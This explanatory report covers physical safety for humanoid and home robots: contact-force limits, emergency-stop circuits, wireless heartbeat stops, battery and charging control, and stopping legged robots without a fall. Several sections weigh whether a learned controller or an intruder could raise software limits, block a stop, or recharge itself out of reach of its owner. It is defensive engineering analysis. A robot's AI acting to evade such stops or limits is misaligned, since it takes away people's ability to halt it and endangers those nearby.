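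For an arm with an effective mass of 15 kg that hits a chest, μ is 15 × 40 / 55, or 10.9 kg. With F = 280 N and k = 25,000 N/m, the permitted speed is 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or 0.54 m/s. When the example humanoid walks into a person, its effective mass is its full 80 kg, which raises μ to 26.7 kg and lowers the permitted speed to 0.34 m/s. The humanoid walks at 1.5 m/s, and at that speed the model predicts a force of about 1,220 N on the chest, more than four times the 280 N limit.

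This table shows how the permitted speed changes with the robot's effective mass. For the clamped chest, it follows Zanella and colleagues' recommendation to use the lower clamping limit of 140 N and assume that the chest cannot move. For the forehead, it uses 130 N.

| Effective mass of the robot | Chest, free to recoil | Chest, clamped | Forehead, free to recoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1.79 m/s | 0.89 m/s | 0.37 m/s |
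| 4 kg | 0.93 m/s | 0.44 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 15 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 30 kg | 0.43 m/s | 0.16 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 80 kg | 0.34 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

A robot would need an effective mass of about 1.4 kg to walk into a chest that is free to recoil at 1.5 m/s and stay within the limit. No humanoid has an effective mass nearly that low, so a humanoid that meets the limits has to slow down near people. At 0.34 m/s, it takes about 15 seconds to cross a five-metre room. Making the robot lighter helps much less if it hits the head. Cutting its mass from 80 kg to 15 kg raises the permitted speed by only 0.02 m/s, because the skull weighs only 4.4 kg and recoils from almost any robot in much the same way.

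The calculated speed is only as accurate as the estimate of effective mass. For an arm, the specification uses half the mass of all moving parts, plus the load. Halving makes sense because the parts near a fixed base hardly move, but in a walking robot every part moves forward. The rule is rough even for arms. Zanella and colleagues note that the true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, and is sometimes higher than the rule gives, which makes the calculated speed unsafe.

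### What crash tests found

People walk into each other at 1.5 m/s without needing hospital treatment, which suggests that the limits are far below the level of serious injury. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) tested this by driving a lightweight arm into a standard frontal crash-test dummy at the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC. They used five speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s and measured the load on the dummy's head, neck and chest. The arm weighed 14 kg and carried a 1 kg impactor. Its effective mass in the tested posture was about 4 kg, roughly half what the specification's rule would give.

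Every injury index that Haddadin and colleagues calculated was in the lowest quarter of the best grade in the European car-safety rating. Tests with several heavier industrial robots supported the broader conclusion that, at speeds up to about 2 m/s, a robot of any mass poses no threat of serious injury to a head that is free to move, as measured by the usual indices. The reduced mass explains why the robot's weight matters so little. At the time, the industrial standard offered a limit of 0.25 m/s as one of three ways to permit work near people, and the researchers called these requirements unnecessarily restrictive.

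Their result and the contact limits differ mainly in the harm they measure. By the spring model, 4 kg hitting a forehead at 2 m/s produces about 1,120 N, nearly nine times the limit of 130 N. Forces between those two values could cause bruises, cuts and perhaps a broken nose. The car indices don't help in that range, because car crash tests usually start at about 10 m/s and the indices mainly separate life-threatening injuries from others. Haddadin and colleagues acknowledge this and call for measures suited to minor injuries. They also left secondary impacts to later research, so the tests do not cover a frail person who hits the floor after the robot pushes them over.

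Clamping was much more dangerous than a collision in open space. A head against a wall cannot move away, so a heavier robot does more harm. Haddadin and colleagues cite a report by the US car workers' union in which most robot injuries involved clamping. They also found that even their light arm could become seriously dangerous in certain nearly straight postures. The crash tests therefore justify some tolerance for bumps in open space, but none where a robot can pin someone against a surface such as a kitchen counter.

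### Building a body that stays within the limits

Designers can reduce a robot's mass with thin shells, hollow limbs and small batteries, but these changes make it less stiff, lower its payload and shorten its working time. Small motors also save weight, and they limit how much power the robot can deliver. Power is force times speed, so a robot that can deliver at most 12.5 W at the hand can push with 50 N at 0.25 m/s or with 25 N at 0.5 m/s, but not with 50 N at 0.5 m/s. The power limit also makes the robot lift slowly.

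The gearing between motor and joint affects safety. A gear ratio of 100 to 1 turns a weak, fast motor into a strong, slow joint, but it also multiplies the rotor's inertia (its resistance to changes in speed), as felt at the joint, by 100 squared, or 10,000. Half a metre from the joint, a small motor with a rotor inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² then acts like an extra 4 kg, compared with 40 grams at a ratio of 10 to 1. With low gearing, a person can push the arm aside even while the motor is off, which engineers call backdrivability. However, at 10 to 1 the motor has to produce ten times the torque to lift the same load. In the same motor, this takes about ten times the current and produces a hundred times the heat, so designers need a bigger and heavier motor.

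A spring between a joint's gear and the limb separates the motor's inertia from the limb in a collision and protects the gears. But a springy arm wobbles when it places a cup on a shelf, and a compressed spring can throw the arm forward when it releases. The safety benefit is also smaller than researchers once thought. Haddadin and colleagues found that softening the joints of their already slightly flexible arm hardly reduced a blow to the head. The force peak lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the arm's ordinary flexibility already kept most of the motor's inertia from contributing to that peak. Two early papers that promoted soft joints had also entered acceleration into the head injury formula in m/s² instead of multiples of gravity. The formula raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so this inflated the result about 300 times.

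A slipping clutch gives way at a set torque, whatever the motor does. If it is set to 30 N·m, a hand half a metre from the joint can push sideways with at most 60 N. The clutch wears and adds weight to every joint, and after it slips, the arm's position has to be measured again. It also doesn't prevent large forces when the arm is nearly straight. When a bent arm straightens against an obstacle, its force along the line from shoulder to hand equals the elbow's torque divided by the elbow's distance from that line. At 5 cm, a 30 N·m clutch allows 600 N, more than four times the clamping limit for the chest. A mechanical stop that keeps the elbow bent reduces this force but shortens the robot's reach.

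In a tendon drive, the motors sit in the torso and pull on the limbs through cables, which keeps the arms light. The cables stretch and wear, and friction makes it harder for the robot to sense what its hand is touching. Tendons reduce the harm from a swinging arm more than the harm from the robot walking into someone, because the body still carries the mass of the motors.

Padding lowers the stiffness in the speed formula. A pad as soft as the chest halves the combined stiffness and raises the permitted speed by about 40 percent, from 0.34 to 0.49 m/s for the example robot. For a hard forehead, the same pad raises the permitted speed more, from 0.16 to 0.43 m/s. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested soft covers on two collaborative arms, the UR10e and the KUKA iiwa. With the covers on, a version of the formula that included their softness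 predicted the safe speeds better overall than the original formula.

However, padding alone would have to be impractically thick to make walking speed acceptable for the example robot. A springy pad would have to compress by about 20 cm to keep the force below 280 N when the 80 kg robot hits someone at 1.5 m/s. Even an ideal foam that pushed back with constant force would have to compress by 10 cm. Padding can also protect against harder blows. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a test that dropped a 5 kg weight onto samples from a height of one metre, an impact of 49 J. Its demonstration robot was a 42 kg humanoid.

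Claims about light arms need checking as well. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) reports that its arm, ARMADA, hit a force gauge with an average of 50.5 N near its top speed, compared with an estimated 575 N for a human palm at a similar speed. The figures given for the palm (1.39 kg, stopped in 13 milliseconds) imply a speed of about 5.4 m/s. By the formula above, even half a kilogram hitting a spring as stiff as a human hand at that speed would produce around 1,000 N, so the gauge may have missed a very short peak. DGUV's test method avoids this problem by putting a spring of known stiffness in front of the sensor and measuring at least 1,000 times a second.

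The home robot NEO combines several of these choices. When its maker, 1X, presented it in October 2025, it weighed 66 pounds (30 kg) and was 1.68 m tall, which made it 5 kg lighter than Unitree's G1 but 36 cm taller. Tendons move its joints, and a soft polymer lattice covers its body. Under the speed formula, a 30 kg robot without padding may walk into a person's chest at no more than 0.43 m/s. This is a quarter higher than the example robot's limit, but still a very slow walk.

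Low mass also means less energy in a fall. But 1X says NEO can lift 154 pounds (70 kg), which takes about 690 N, so its motors are strong enough to clamp someone with a force well above the limit. Although NEO's body reduces the harm from a bump, the software that controls its motors has to keep it from squeezing someone too hard.

### Limits in metal and limits in software

Many robots meet the contact limits through their settings. A collaborative arm measures the torque in its joints and stops when it exceeds a threshold. The installer chooses the threshold and the top speed to suit the task. Such limits are inexpensive and flexible, so the robot can use more force when nobody is near.

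DGUV accepts force and speed limits only as safety functions of PL d. When engineers measure contact forces, they have to switch off any limit that doesn't meet this level or assume the worst case. An installer must unlock and change the settings to put a robot into service, so somebody always has the means to raise the limits. DGUV wants operators to inspect the system once a year and include the contact forces, which can change as joints and brakes wear or when someone changes the program.

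A torque limit that acts after contact may come too late to reduce the force of the first impact, because the peak force in the crash tests was over within 10 milliseconds. That force therefore depends on mass, padding and the robot's speed at contact. Clamping lasts longer, so software has time to release the person. A designer can therefore rely on a certified torque limit more confidently for clamping than for the first impact, as long as the limit works.

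An intruder, or a learned controller that can reach the settings, may raise a software threshold, but neither can use software to change the limits imposed by a clutch, a small motor or a low mass. One compromise is to limit the motor current with a separate circuit that the robot's computer cannot adjust. Someone with physical access to the robot could still replace the circuit or the clutch.

Class I robots have to stay weak through their hardware alone. Ferraro and colleagues explain that their maximum force of 50 N is below the onset of pain for every part of the body in the Mainz study. But by the spring model, an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg that hits a forehead at the permitted 0.25 m/s would produce about 150 N. This is slightly more than the 130 N limit, so even a robot that meets the strictest hardware definition needs to stay away from faces.

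### Whether a person could overpower Optimus

In August 2021 Elon Musk promised similar safety for Optimus, Tesla's planned humanoid. Quartz quoted him as saying it would be "slow enough so you can run from it, and most likely overpower it." In a 2022 interview he also described two safeguards that don't make the body weaker: a chip that nobody can update remotely and commands that deactivate the robot at once.

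Morris (2021), in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*, reports that Tesla planned a robot that could run at 5 miles per hour (2.2 m/s), carry 45 pounds and lift 150 pounds. An adult jogging at 3 m/s could outrun it with enough space, but a toddler or someone with a walking frame could not, and a kitchen is too small for anyone to run far.

The claim that a person could overpower the robot is weaker. Lifting 150 pounds (68 kg) takes about 670 N, so the robot could lift many adults off the floor, leaving them nothing to push against. A shoving match would be closer, because friction limits how hard each side can push. Tesla gave the weight of its 2022 prototype as 73 kg, which allows a push of about 430 N on linoleum, compared with 470 N for an 80 kg man and 350 N for a 60 kg woman. A heavy man might therefore win a shoving match but lose if the robot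 got hold of him. A robot also doesn't tire before its battery runs down, and it won't let go because of pain.

In December 2023 Tesla presented a second generation of the robot, which it described as 10 kg lighter and 30 percent faster at walking. The lower weight makes the robot easier to push over, but the higher speed makes it harder to outrun. Unitree's H1, at 3.3 m/s, is already faster than the jogger. Musk said the robot would be limited "mechanically", but neither Morris nor Quartz reports a gear ratio, a motor rating or a clutch that would enforce the limit. Without such a constraint, the promise is only a statement of intent, and a new motor or software update can undo it.

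### Useful strength, knives and boiling soup

The promise also conflicts with the reason for buying such a robot. A hand that lifts a 15 kg box pushes upwards with about 147 N, which is more than the clamping limit for the chest. Helping someone out of a chair takes far more force. If the hardware keeps every contact below the limits, the robot can fold laundry and carry plates but not move a washing machine.

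There are several ways to make a robot useful within these limits. The limits apply to contact with people, so the robot may use its full strength whenever sensors confirm that nobody is within reach. Springs or counterweights can carry the arm's own weight, so the motor can be small. Two arms can share a load. A buyer can also do without heavy lifting, since many household objects weigh less than two kilograms. The first option relies on sensors and software again, while springs, counterweights and a second arm raise the limit on useful work without removing it. A robot strong enough to lift an adult therefore cannot be made harmless by limiting its strength.

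A weak robot can be dangerous if it holds the wrong object. A Class I robot pushing a knife with 10 N, a fifth of the force it may exert, produces a pressure of 1,000 N/cm² if the knife's point has an area of one square millimetre. That is about eight times the pressure limit for the breastbone. A robot can also scald someone by tilting a pot of boiling soup, without pressing on them at all. A lawsuit against the maker Figure AI concerns the force of the robot itself, but measuring force at the bare hand does not show how dangerous a held knife or pot would be.

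The standards deal with sharp edges by excluding them. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) lists the absence of sharp contacts as a requirement for power and force limiting. The ISO draft on machine contact also excludes sharp edges, along with very hot surfaces. In a factory, the engineer knows which tool the robot will hold, and DGUV requires the assessment to include the tool and the workpiece. The engineer can put a blade behind a guard or have the robot turn it away from the operator while the robot moves.

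A home robot may pick up whatever is on the table, including a knife or a bowl of hot soup. At NEO's launch, 1X said that the robot would not handle hot, heavy or sharp things. This restriction covers both objects, provided the robot recognises them, but the owner loses most of the help with cooking. The protection also then depends on the software that decides what the hand may grasp, rather than on the robot's body.

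### What the standard for home robots covers

The contact limits in ISO 10218-2 are meant for industry. A separate standard from 2014, ISO 13482, covers service robots, including those for personal use. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft covers robots in personal and commercial use, bases requirements on the conditions under which people and robots touch, and adds information on functional safety, the reliability of the control system's safeguards.

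The revision does not cover industrial or medical robots. According to ISO, an earlier draft also had no requirements for service robots that operate in road traffic or carry people, so a robot that lifts someone out of bed may need separate rules.

A standard for homes also needs data about the people who live there. The Mainz study tested healthy adults, Fraunhofer's stiffness values describe people of working age, and the draft limits for machinery focus on adults. A toddler is smaller and lighter, and an older person may bruise or break a bone more easily. A manufacturer that applies the industrial limits to a home robot is therefore extrapolating to the people a collision would probably hurt most.

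## Cutting the power: emergency stops and energy supply

A robot strong enough to lift an adult stays dangerous as long as its motors have power. Cutting that power takes away the robot's strength whatever its software is doing, provided the software can't block the cut. Factories have used standard circuits for this for decades, and engineers can calculate how often they fail. It is harder to cut the power to a robot that carries its own battery and takes its orders by radio.

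### From the button to the motor

A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action, usually by pushing a red button. An early edition of the emergency-stop standard (ISO, 1996) required the stop to override all other functions in every operating mode.

Siemens describes a typical circuit in which a button opens two contacts at once. The contacts are "positively driven", meaning a rigid link pushes them apart, so a hard press can tear open a contact that has stuck. Each contact belongs to its own circuit, and current must flow through both circuits for the robot to run, so a cut cable also stops it.

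A safety relay, or in larger installations a safety controller, monitors both circuits. When either circuit opens, the relay or controller switches off two contactors, which are heavy electrically operated switches placed one after the other in the motor's supply. A coil holds each contactor closed against a spring, so the contactor opens when the coil loses its current. Either contactor can cut the supply alone, so the motor still loses power if a large current has welded the other's contacts together.

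Before a restart, the relay checks that both button contacts have closed again and that both contactors are open. DigiKey describes similar monitoring for welded contacts in a demonstration with a safety controller. The relay can detect a weld only when it tries to open the contactor, so a weld can go unnoticed for a year if nothing switches the contactors in that time. This is a good reason to press the button regularly as a test.

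Many newer drives, the electronics that feed a motor, have an input called safe torque off. A drive turns its motor by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. Safe torque off blocks those switching signals, so the motor produces no torque even while the drive is still connected to its supply. This avoids relying on contacts that can wear out or weld shut. It doesn't replace locking out the power before repairs, because dangerous voltage may remain inside the drive.

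Without motor torque, a raised arm sinks under its own weight, and a robot on wheels keeps rolling. Robot joints therefore often have brakes that a spring presses shut and an electromagnet holds open, so they engage when the power is lost. Restarting the robot requires a manual reset, as with an interlocked gate. Releasing the emergency stop button only allows someone to give a separate start command.

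### Stop categories and when each is right

Machine standards define three stop categories. Category 0 removes power from the motors at once. Category 1 uses the motors to brake and then removes the power. Category 2 brakes the same way but leaves the power on. According to SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, safe torque off corresponds to category 0, while a timed version that lets the drive brake first corresponds to category 1.

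A Category 0 stop suits machines that come to rest quickly without power and machines whose drive may be faulty. JVL's *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050* notes that opening the main switch has the same effect as a Category 0 stop. Removing a robot's only battery does too.

Category 1 is better for a machine that would coast. Suppose a wheeled robot rolls at 1.5 m/s and has no mechanical brakes. If rolling resistance equals 2 percent of its weight, it takes nearly 8 seconds and 5.7 m to stop after a power cut. If its motors brake it evenly over 0.8 s, it stops in 0.6 m. But the motors themselves may be faulty, so a timer should cut the power after a fixed delay whether or not the robot has stopped. A circuit in *Safety application examples* monitors whether the drive has stopped within its allotted time. The delay should be only slightly longer than a normal stop, since a faulty drive can keep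 pushing until the power is cut.

A Category 2 stop suits ordinary pauses and equipment that needs power to stay safe, such as an electromagnet holding a steel plate. However, *Stop Categories* reports that the international and US standards do not permit it for emergency stops.

The sources differ on whether an emergency stop should be category 0 or category 1. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* assigns emergency stops to category 1, while the Siemens circuit uses category 0. Schneider Electric bases the choice on the risk assessment and the machine's function, which is more sensible than a fixed rule.

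A humanoid is hard to place in this scheme because it needs power to remain standing. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their G1's halt to category 1, because the robot brakes under power. But if the power never goes off, the halt fits the definition of category 2, which would rule it out as an emergency stop.

### Calculating how often the chain fails

Siemens divides a safety chain into parts that detect the need to stop, evaluate the signal and react by switching off the hazard. To show how engineers calculate its reliability, Ding and colleagues quote a Siemens reference example for an emergency stop with duplicated contactors:

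| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per hour | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 12% |
| Evaluation: safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 68% |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% |
| Whole chain | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% |

The rates add up because a dangerous failure in any of the three parts can defeat the stop. The total is one dangerous failure in 136 million hours, or about 15,500 years of continuous running. Performance level e requires a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in about 1,140 years, so the chain's rate is about one fourteenth of the limit. Among 10,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, one chain would fail dangerously about every three and a half years.

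The figure for the contactors depends on how often they switch, because switching wears them out. Engineers start from B10, the number of operations after which 10 percent of a batch has failed. The dangerous failure rate of one contactor is then about

λ = 0.1 × d × n / B10

where d is the share of failures that are dangerous and n is the number of operations per hour. With a B10 of one million, a dangerous share of 73 percent and one operation an hour, λ is 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

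Overheating or a bad production batch can disable both contactors, which would almost never be broken at the same time if they failed independently. Under IEC 62061, a second standard for such calculations, Ding and colleagues describe a conservative assumption that 10 percent of failures have a common cause. With the inputs assumed here, that gives 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ for the pair, which matches the contactor figure in the study's table for that standard. Nearly all of this figure comes from failures that disable both contactors together.

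This is five times the contactor figure from the first method, and it raises the total for the chain to 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 9,200 years. The two accepted methods give results thousands of years apart for the same hardware, so only the order of magnitude means much. Both results are far better than the PL d that most industrial robots need.

The red button on an emergency stop doesn't show the performance level (PL) of the circuit behind it, and Siemens offers designs from PL c to PL e. The PL calculation assumes correct wiring and maintenance, and applies only to the parts in Siemens's example. Ding and colleagues could not complete this calculation for their humanoid, because a radio message and the robot's unrated balancing software replace the contactors.

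### Whether the robot's software can prevent the stop

A low failure rate offers little protection if a hijacker or a learned controller can deliberately block the emergency stop. The most important test is therefore whether the software being stopped can prevent the stop.

A hardwired power cut passes this test. Once the contactors open, no program on the robot's computer can turn the motors, as long as that computer cannot control the contactor coils. The stop still depends on someone reaching the button and on the wiring not having been tampered with.

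An emergency-stop button that only sends a message to the main computer can look identical to one that cuts the motors' power directly. A program on the computer has to read the message and stop the motors, and it may never do so if it has crashed or been altered. PLCnext's *Additional application examples* warns that using its emergency-stop software block is not enough to reach a required performance level, which also depends on suitable safety hardware. A buyer can check for this weakness by supporting the robot's weight, disabling the main computer's stop program and pressing the button. If the motors keep their power, the button depends on software.

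A phone app has the same weakness, and it also needs a charged phone, a working network and sometimes the maker's servers. A robot walking at 1.5 m/s covers 12 m in the eight seconds someone might take to unlock the phone and find the right screen. An app is therefore a poor emergency stop for a robot that can hurt someone, although it is convenient for pausing a robot vacuum cleaner.

A wireless stop can be designed so that it doesn't depend on a stop message getting through. The transmitter sends a heartbeat, a repeated signal that allows the robot to run, and the receiver stops the robot if the signal is missing for longer than a set time. A flat transmitter battery or a jammed radio channel therefore stops the robot. The protocol Ding and colleagues used also numbers its messages and adds a checksum, so that the receiver can reject old or garbled ones. This guards against interference,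 but a forger could calculate a valid checksum, so protection against hijacking also needs cryptographic authentication.

In the cell at Siemens, messages normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the receiver waited at most 192 milliseconds before treating the link as lost. A person walks about 31 cm in that time. A shorter wait would reduce this distance but cause more false stops when the radio dropped a few messages. Ding and colleagues kept the robot within range of a single access point. A robot that roams a building has to switch between access points, which can delay messages and may require a longer wait.

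They tested the loss of signal in four ways, including switching off the access point and disconnecting the antenna, with three trials each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. With only twelve trials, however, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The slowest stop also took 0.2 s longer than the 1.1 s they give as the worst case for an ordinary stop command, so a safety distance would have to allow for the longer time.

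These trials also relied on the robot's own software to stop it. The receiver was a program on the G1's ordinary computer, which then sent a halt request to the balancing software. If someone altered that computer, the robot could keep running despite a stop command or a missing heartbeat. A wireless stop passes the test only if its receiver is separate from the main computer and acts directly on the contactors or on safe torque off.

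### Musk's read-only stop chip

In April 2022 Elon Musk proposed another kind of stop for Optimus. Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* quotes him as wanting "a localized rom chip on the robot that cannot be updated over the air". In Musk Words' unofficial transcript, *Elon Musk*, this chip would make the robot stop if anyone told it to, though Quartz reported the chip and the stop commands as separate features.

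ROM, or read-only memory, holds a program that nobody can change after manufacture, so an intruder could not rewrite it over the internet and a faulty update could not break it. But the chip would also need its own microphone and its own connection to the motors' power supply. Otherwise, the main computer could block the sound before it reached the chip, or ignore the chip's signal to stop. Musk did not say how the chip would be connected.

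Speech is also a less dependable trigger than a button. A factory may be too loud, and a person with a robot arm against their chest may be unable to shout. ISO (2006) defines an emergency stop device as one that a person operates by hand, so a voice command could supplement a button but not replace it. If anyone's voice can stop the robot, a child or a television could do it by accident, which is usually harmless but could be dangerous when the robot is helping someone down the stairs. If the chip turned out to recognise children's voices badly, Tesla would have to replace it in every robot, because the feature that keeps intruders out also prevents software repairs.

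No public evidence shows that Tesla has built the stop chip. The chip it has announced for Optimus, the AI5, will handle perception, planning and motor control, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026), so a stop chip would have to overrule it. Tesla still has time to add one, since Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that parts of the design are still changing and that Musk expects the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. For now, Tesla keeps the robots in its factories within closely supervised zones, according to Clubic's *Tesla : des employés ont rechigné à former les robots humanoïdes Optimus*.

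| Means of stopping | What it depends on | Can the robot's software block it? | Known to exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired power cut | Button, wiring, contactors or safe torque off | No | Yes, standard in factories |
| Button that sends a message | The main computer's program | Yes | Yes |
| Phone app | Phone, network, the main computer's program | Yes | Yes, in consumer robots |
| Wireless stop with a heartbeat | Transmitter, radio link, receiver | Only if the receiver acts through the main computer | Yes, and in the Siemens cell it does act through that computer |
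| Read-only chip that obeys "stop" | Microphone, speech recognition, connection to the motors | Depends on how the chip is connected | No public evidence |

### Batteries and charging as a means of control

Battery life limits how long a mobile robot can stay out of control, but it doesn't limit the harm the robot can do before the battery is empty. Unitree advertises about two hours for the G1, which is far too long to prevent an accident. In that time, a robot walking at 1.5 m/s could cover almost 11 km. A 400 watt-hour battery holds 1.44 million joules, about 16,000 times the kinetic energy of the example humanoid at a walk.

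A removable battery gives the owner a simple way to keep an idle robot off. With the pack in a locked cupboard, neither a hijacker nor a software fault can start the robot. Taking the pack out of a moving robot is riskier, because someone has to come within reach of its arms. If the robot has two packs so that it can keep running while one is replaced, both have to come out.

The emergency stop can also be built into the battery pack. Lithium packs usually include an electronic switch that disconnects the cells if they overheat or deliver too much current. A maker could connect this switch to a separate wireless receiver, so that a person could cut power to the whole robot from a safe distance. This stop would pass the software test only if the robot's main computer could not switch the pack back on.

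Controlling the charging points stops a robot more slowly. An owner can require a member of staff to inspect the robot and approve each charge on a system the robot cannot reach. Without approval, the robot runs down within hours, even if everyone has forgotten about it, so each approval acts like a heartbeat signal with a very long delay. This works only if the robot has no other source of energy. A robot with good hands and a portable charger could plug itself into an ordinary wall socket, so the charging electronics should be in a fixed dock that the owner can lock or switch off. This does not restrain an owner who wants to misuse the robot, because the owner controls the dock.

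Robots that change their own batteries weaken this form of control further. The Chinese company UBTech presented one in 2025, the Walker S2. If a pack lasts two hours and recharges in two, a robot with one pack in its body and another on the charger can work around the clock, except during swaps. People can then control its energy only at the battery rack. The rack has to lock each pack and release it only with permission from a system outside the robot. Switching off the rack's charger is not enough, because ten full packs would still power the robot for twenty hours.

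### Why a working stop may not help

Emergency stops often depend on a second person. The injured engineer at Tesla's factory had a colleague close enough to press the button, but Robert Williams at the Ford plant had nobody nearby. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls emergency stops a backup and says they must be available wherever someone might need them.

That is easy to arrange around an arm bolted in place but difficult for a robot that walks through a building. A person 5 m from a wall button needs about three seconds to reach it, and the robot can walk 4.7 m in that time. A button on the robot's back moves with it, but anyone pressing it has to come within reach of the robot's arms. A wireless transmitter on each worker's belt solves both problems, though visitors also need one. Where several robots work together, each transmitter has to show clearly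 which robots it stops, or a worker may make the same mistake as the Tesla engineer.

People also have to know how to stop the robot, and Kenji Urada's colleagues did not. In a factory, every worker can practise pressing the button during training, which also checks whether the contactors have welded shut. In a home, the person nearest the robot may be a guest or a small child who doesn't know how to stop it.

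Cutting the power can also leave someone trapped. Once engaged, spring brakes hold the arm in place, even if it is pressing a person against a wall. The 1996 ISO edition therefore did not allow an emergency stop to impair any means of freeing trapped people. A robot needs a brake release that works without power, and rescuers have to support the arm before using the release, or it may drop onto the trapped person.

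Cutting the power can also make a robot drop its load. A gripper that a spring holds closed keeps its grip, but an electromagnet releases what it is holding. A 15 kg box that falls one metre lands with 147 J of kinetic energy, more than the example humanoid has at a walk. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that interrupting a physical action can create new risks. He recommends interrupting the robot's work at random points by withdrawing its permission to act, comparing what it does with an approved plan and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors.

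To stop safely, a robot that carries boxes might brake, keep its gripper closed and then cut power to its arm. But if a robot is lifting a person out of a chair, there may be no point during the lift when a sudden power cut is safe. A two-legged robot has the same problem even when it carries nothing, because its motors hold up its own weight.

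## Stopping a legged robot without making it fall

A two-legged robot stays upright by correcting its balance many times a second. Sensors measure how far the body tilts, software calculates a response, and motors in the hips, knees and ankles carry it out. Engineers call such a robot dynamically stable. Cutting the power makes a factory arm safe, but it creates a new hazard with a two-legged robot, which falls when the corrections end.

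### How much harm a fall can do

The example humanoid's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor when it stands and about 0.2 m when it lies on the ground. A fall therefore releases 80 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.7 m, or about 550 J. Cutting the robot's power to keep it from walking into someone makes it fall, which releases about six times the 90 J of kinetic energy it had while walking.

If the legs fold, the robot drops roughly where it stands, and a free fall of 0.7 m takes less than 0.4 s. If the joints stay stiff, it topples like a plank. A uniform plank 1.8 m tall that releases 550 J as it falls lands with its upper end moving at about 6.4 m/s. The contact limits for industrial robots allow an 80 kg robot to hit a forehead at no more than 0.16 m/s.

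After the fall, the robot may be lying on someone. It weighs about 785 N, and the person underneath has to bear part of that weight. The limit for clamping a chest is 140 N. Without power the robot can't get up, so somebody has to lift it off.

The example robot is somewhat heavier than average. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, which drew on data for more than 160 humanoid models. The average model weighs 66 kg and is 1.63 m tall. All the models have a shell of hard metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic, except those made by 1X and Clone.

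Spring brakes hold a factory arm in place after a power cut, but they don't stop a walking robot from falling. If the joints lock while the centre of mass is directly above the supporting foot, with the toes 15 cm ahead, the centre of mass has to rise by only 1.2 cm for the robot to tip over its toes. That takes about 10 J, and the robot has 90 J of kinetic energy.

To stop, the robot has to take another step. In a simple model of a mass balanced on a light leg, the foot must land ahead of the centre of mass by the walking speed times √(h/g), where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration of gravity. Engineers call this spot the capture point. For the example robot, it is 1.5 × √(0.9/9.81), or about 0.45 m, ahead. The motors and balance software must keep working, and the floor must keep supporting the robot, until the foot lands there.

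### The fail-passive gap

Machine safety standards assume that machines are fail-passive, meaning that they become safe when they lose power. A legged robot's safe state is a balanced stand, which lasts only as long as the robot has energy and its software works. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". An opened contactor stays open without power, but a robot left standing after a stop will fall when its battery runs out unless it gets down first.

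To find exactly where the gap lies, they built everything around the G1 humanoid in their cell, including the light curtain, from certified parts. Anything that nobody could certify then had to be in the robot itself.

Engineers can use established methods to assess the stop chain up to the point where the command leaves the safety controller. Two later links have no rating. One is the program on the robot that receives the command, which a manufacturer could move to safety-rated hardware. The other is the balancing software. Buying different equipment would not solve the lack of a rating there, because nobody has established how often the software fails dangerously or which of its faults the robot would detect. Ding and colleagues have also not yet calculated a performance level for the sensors and controllers in their cell.

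A factory arm should stop as fast as its brakes allow, but a humanoid that stops too abruptly can lose its balance. It should stop as quickly as it can while still being able to recover, and how quickly that is depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. Engineers planning a safety distance therefore have to assume that the stop command will arrive at the worst point in the stride.

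### How long the stop takes

Ding and colleagues give a time for each step between a person breaking a light beam and the robot standing still:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Safety controller reads the signal | 4–10 ms | Settings |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms | Measurement |
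| Program on the robot handles the message | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measurement from video |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 s. The part that engineers can certify takes only 0.1 s of this, and the robot takes the other 1.0 s, so a faster light curtain or controller would save at most 0.1 s.

The total also applies only when the radio message arrives normally. If the link fails, the 192 ms wait replaces the 39 ms and raises the total to about 1.27 s, which probably explains the slowest stop in the trials with a broken link.

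Ding and colleagues estimate how far the robot can advance in this time by multiplying its speed by the whole response time and adding the distance it covers while slowing down. For the example robot, moving at 1.5 m/s and slowing evenly over the last second, this gives 1.65 + 0.75, or 2.4 m. The estimate is cautious because the response time already includes the slowing phase, so the formula counts that phase twice. Counting it once gives about 0.9 m. Measurements are needed to show which figure is closer, and Ding and colleagues left stopping distances at different speeds to a follow-up study, along with the rate of false alarms.

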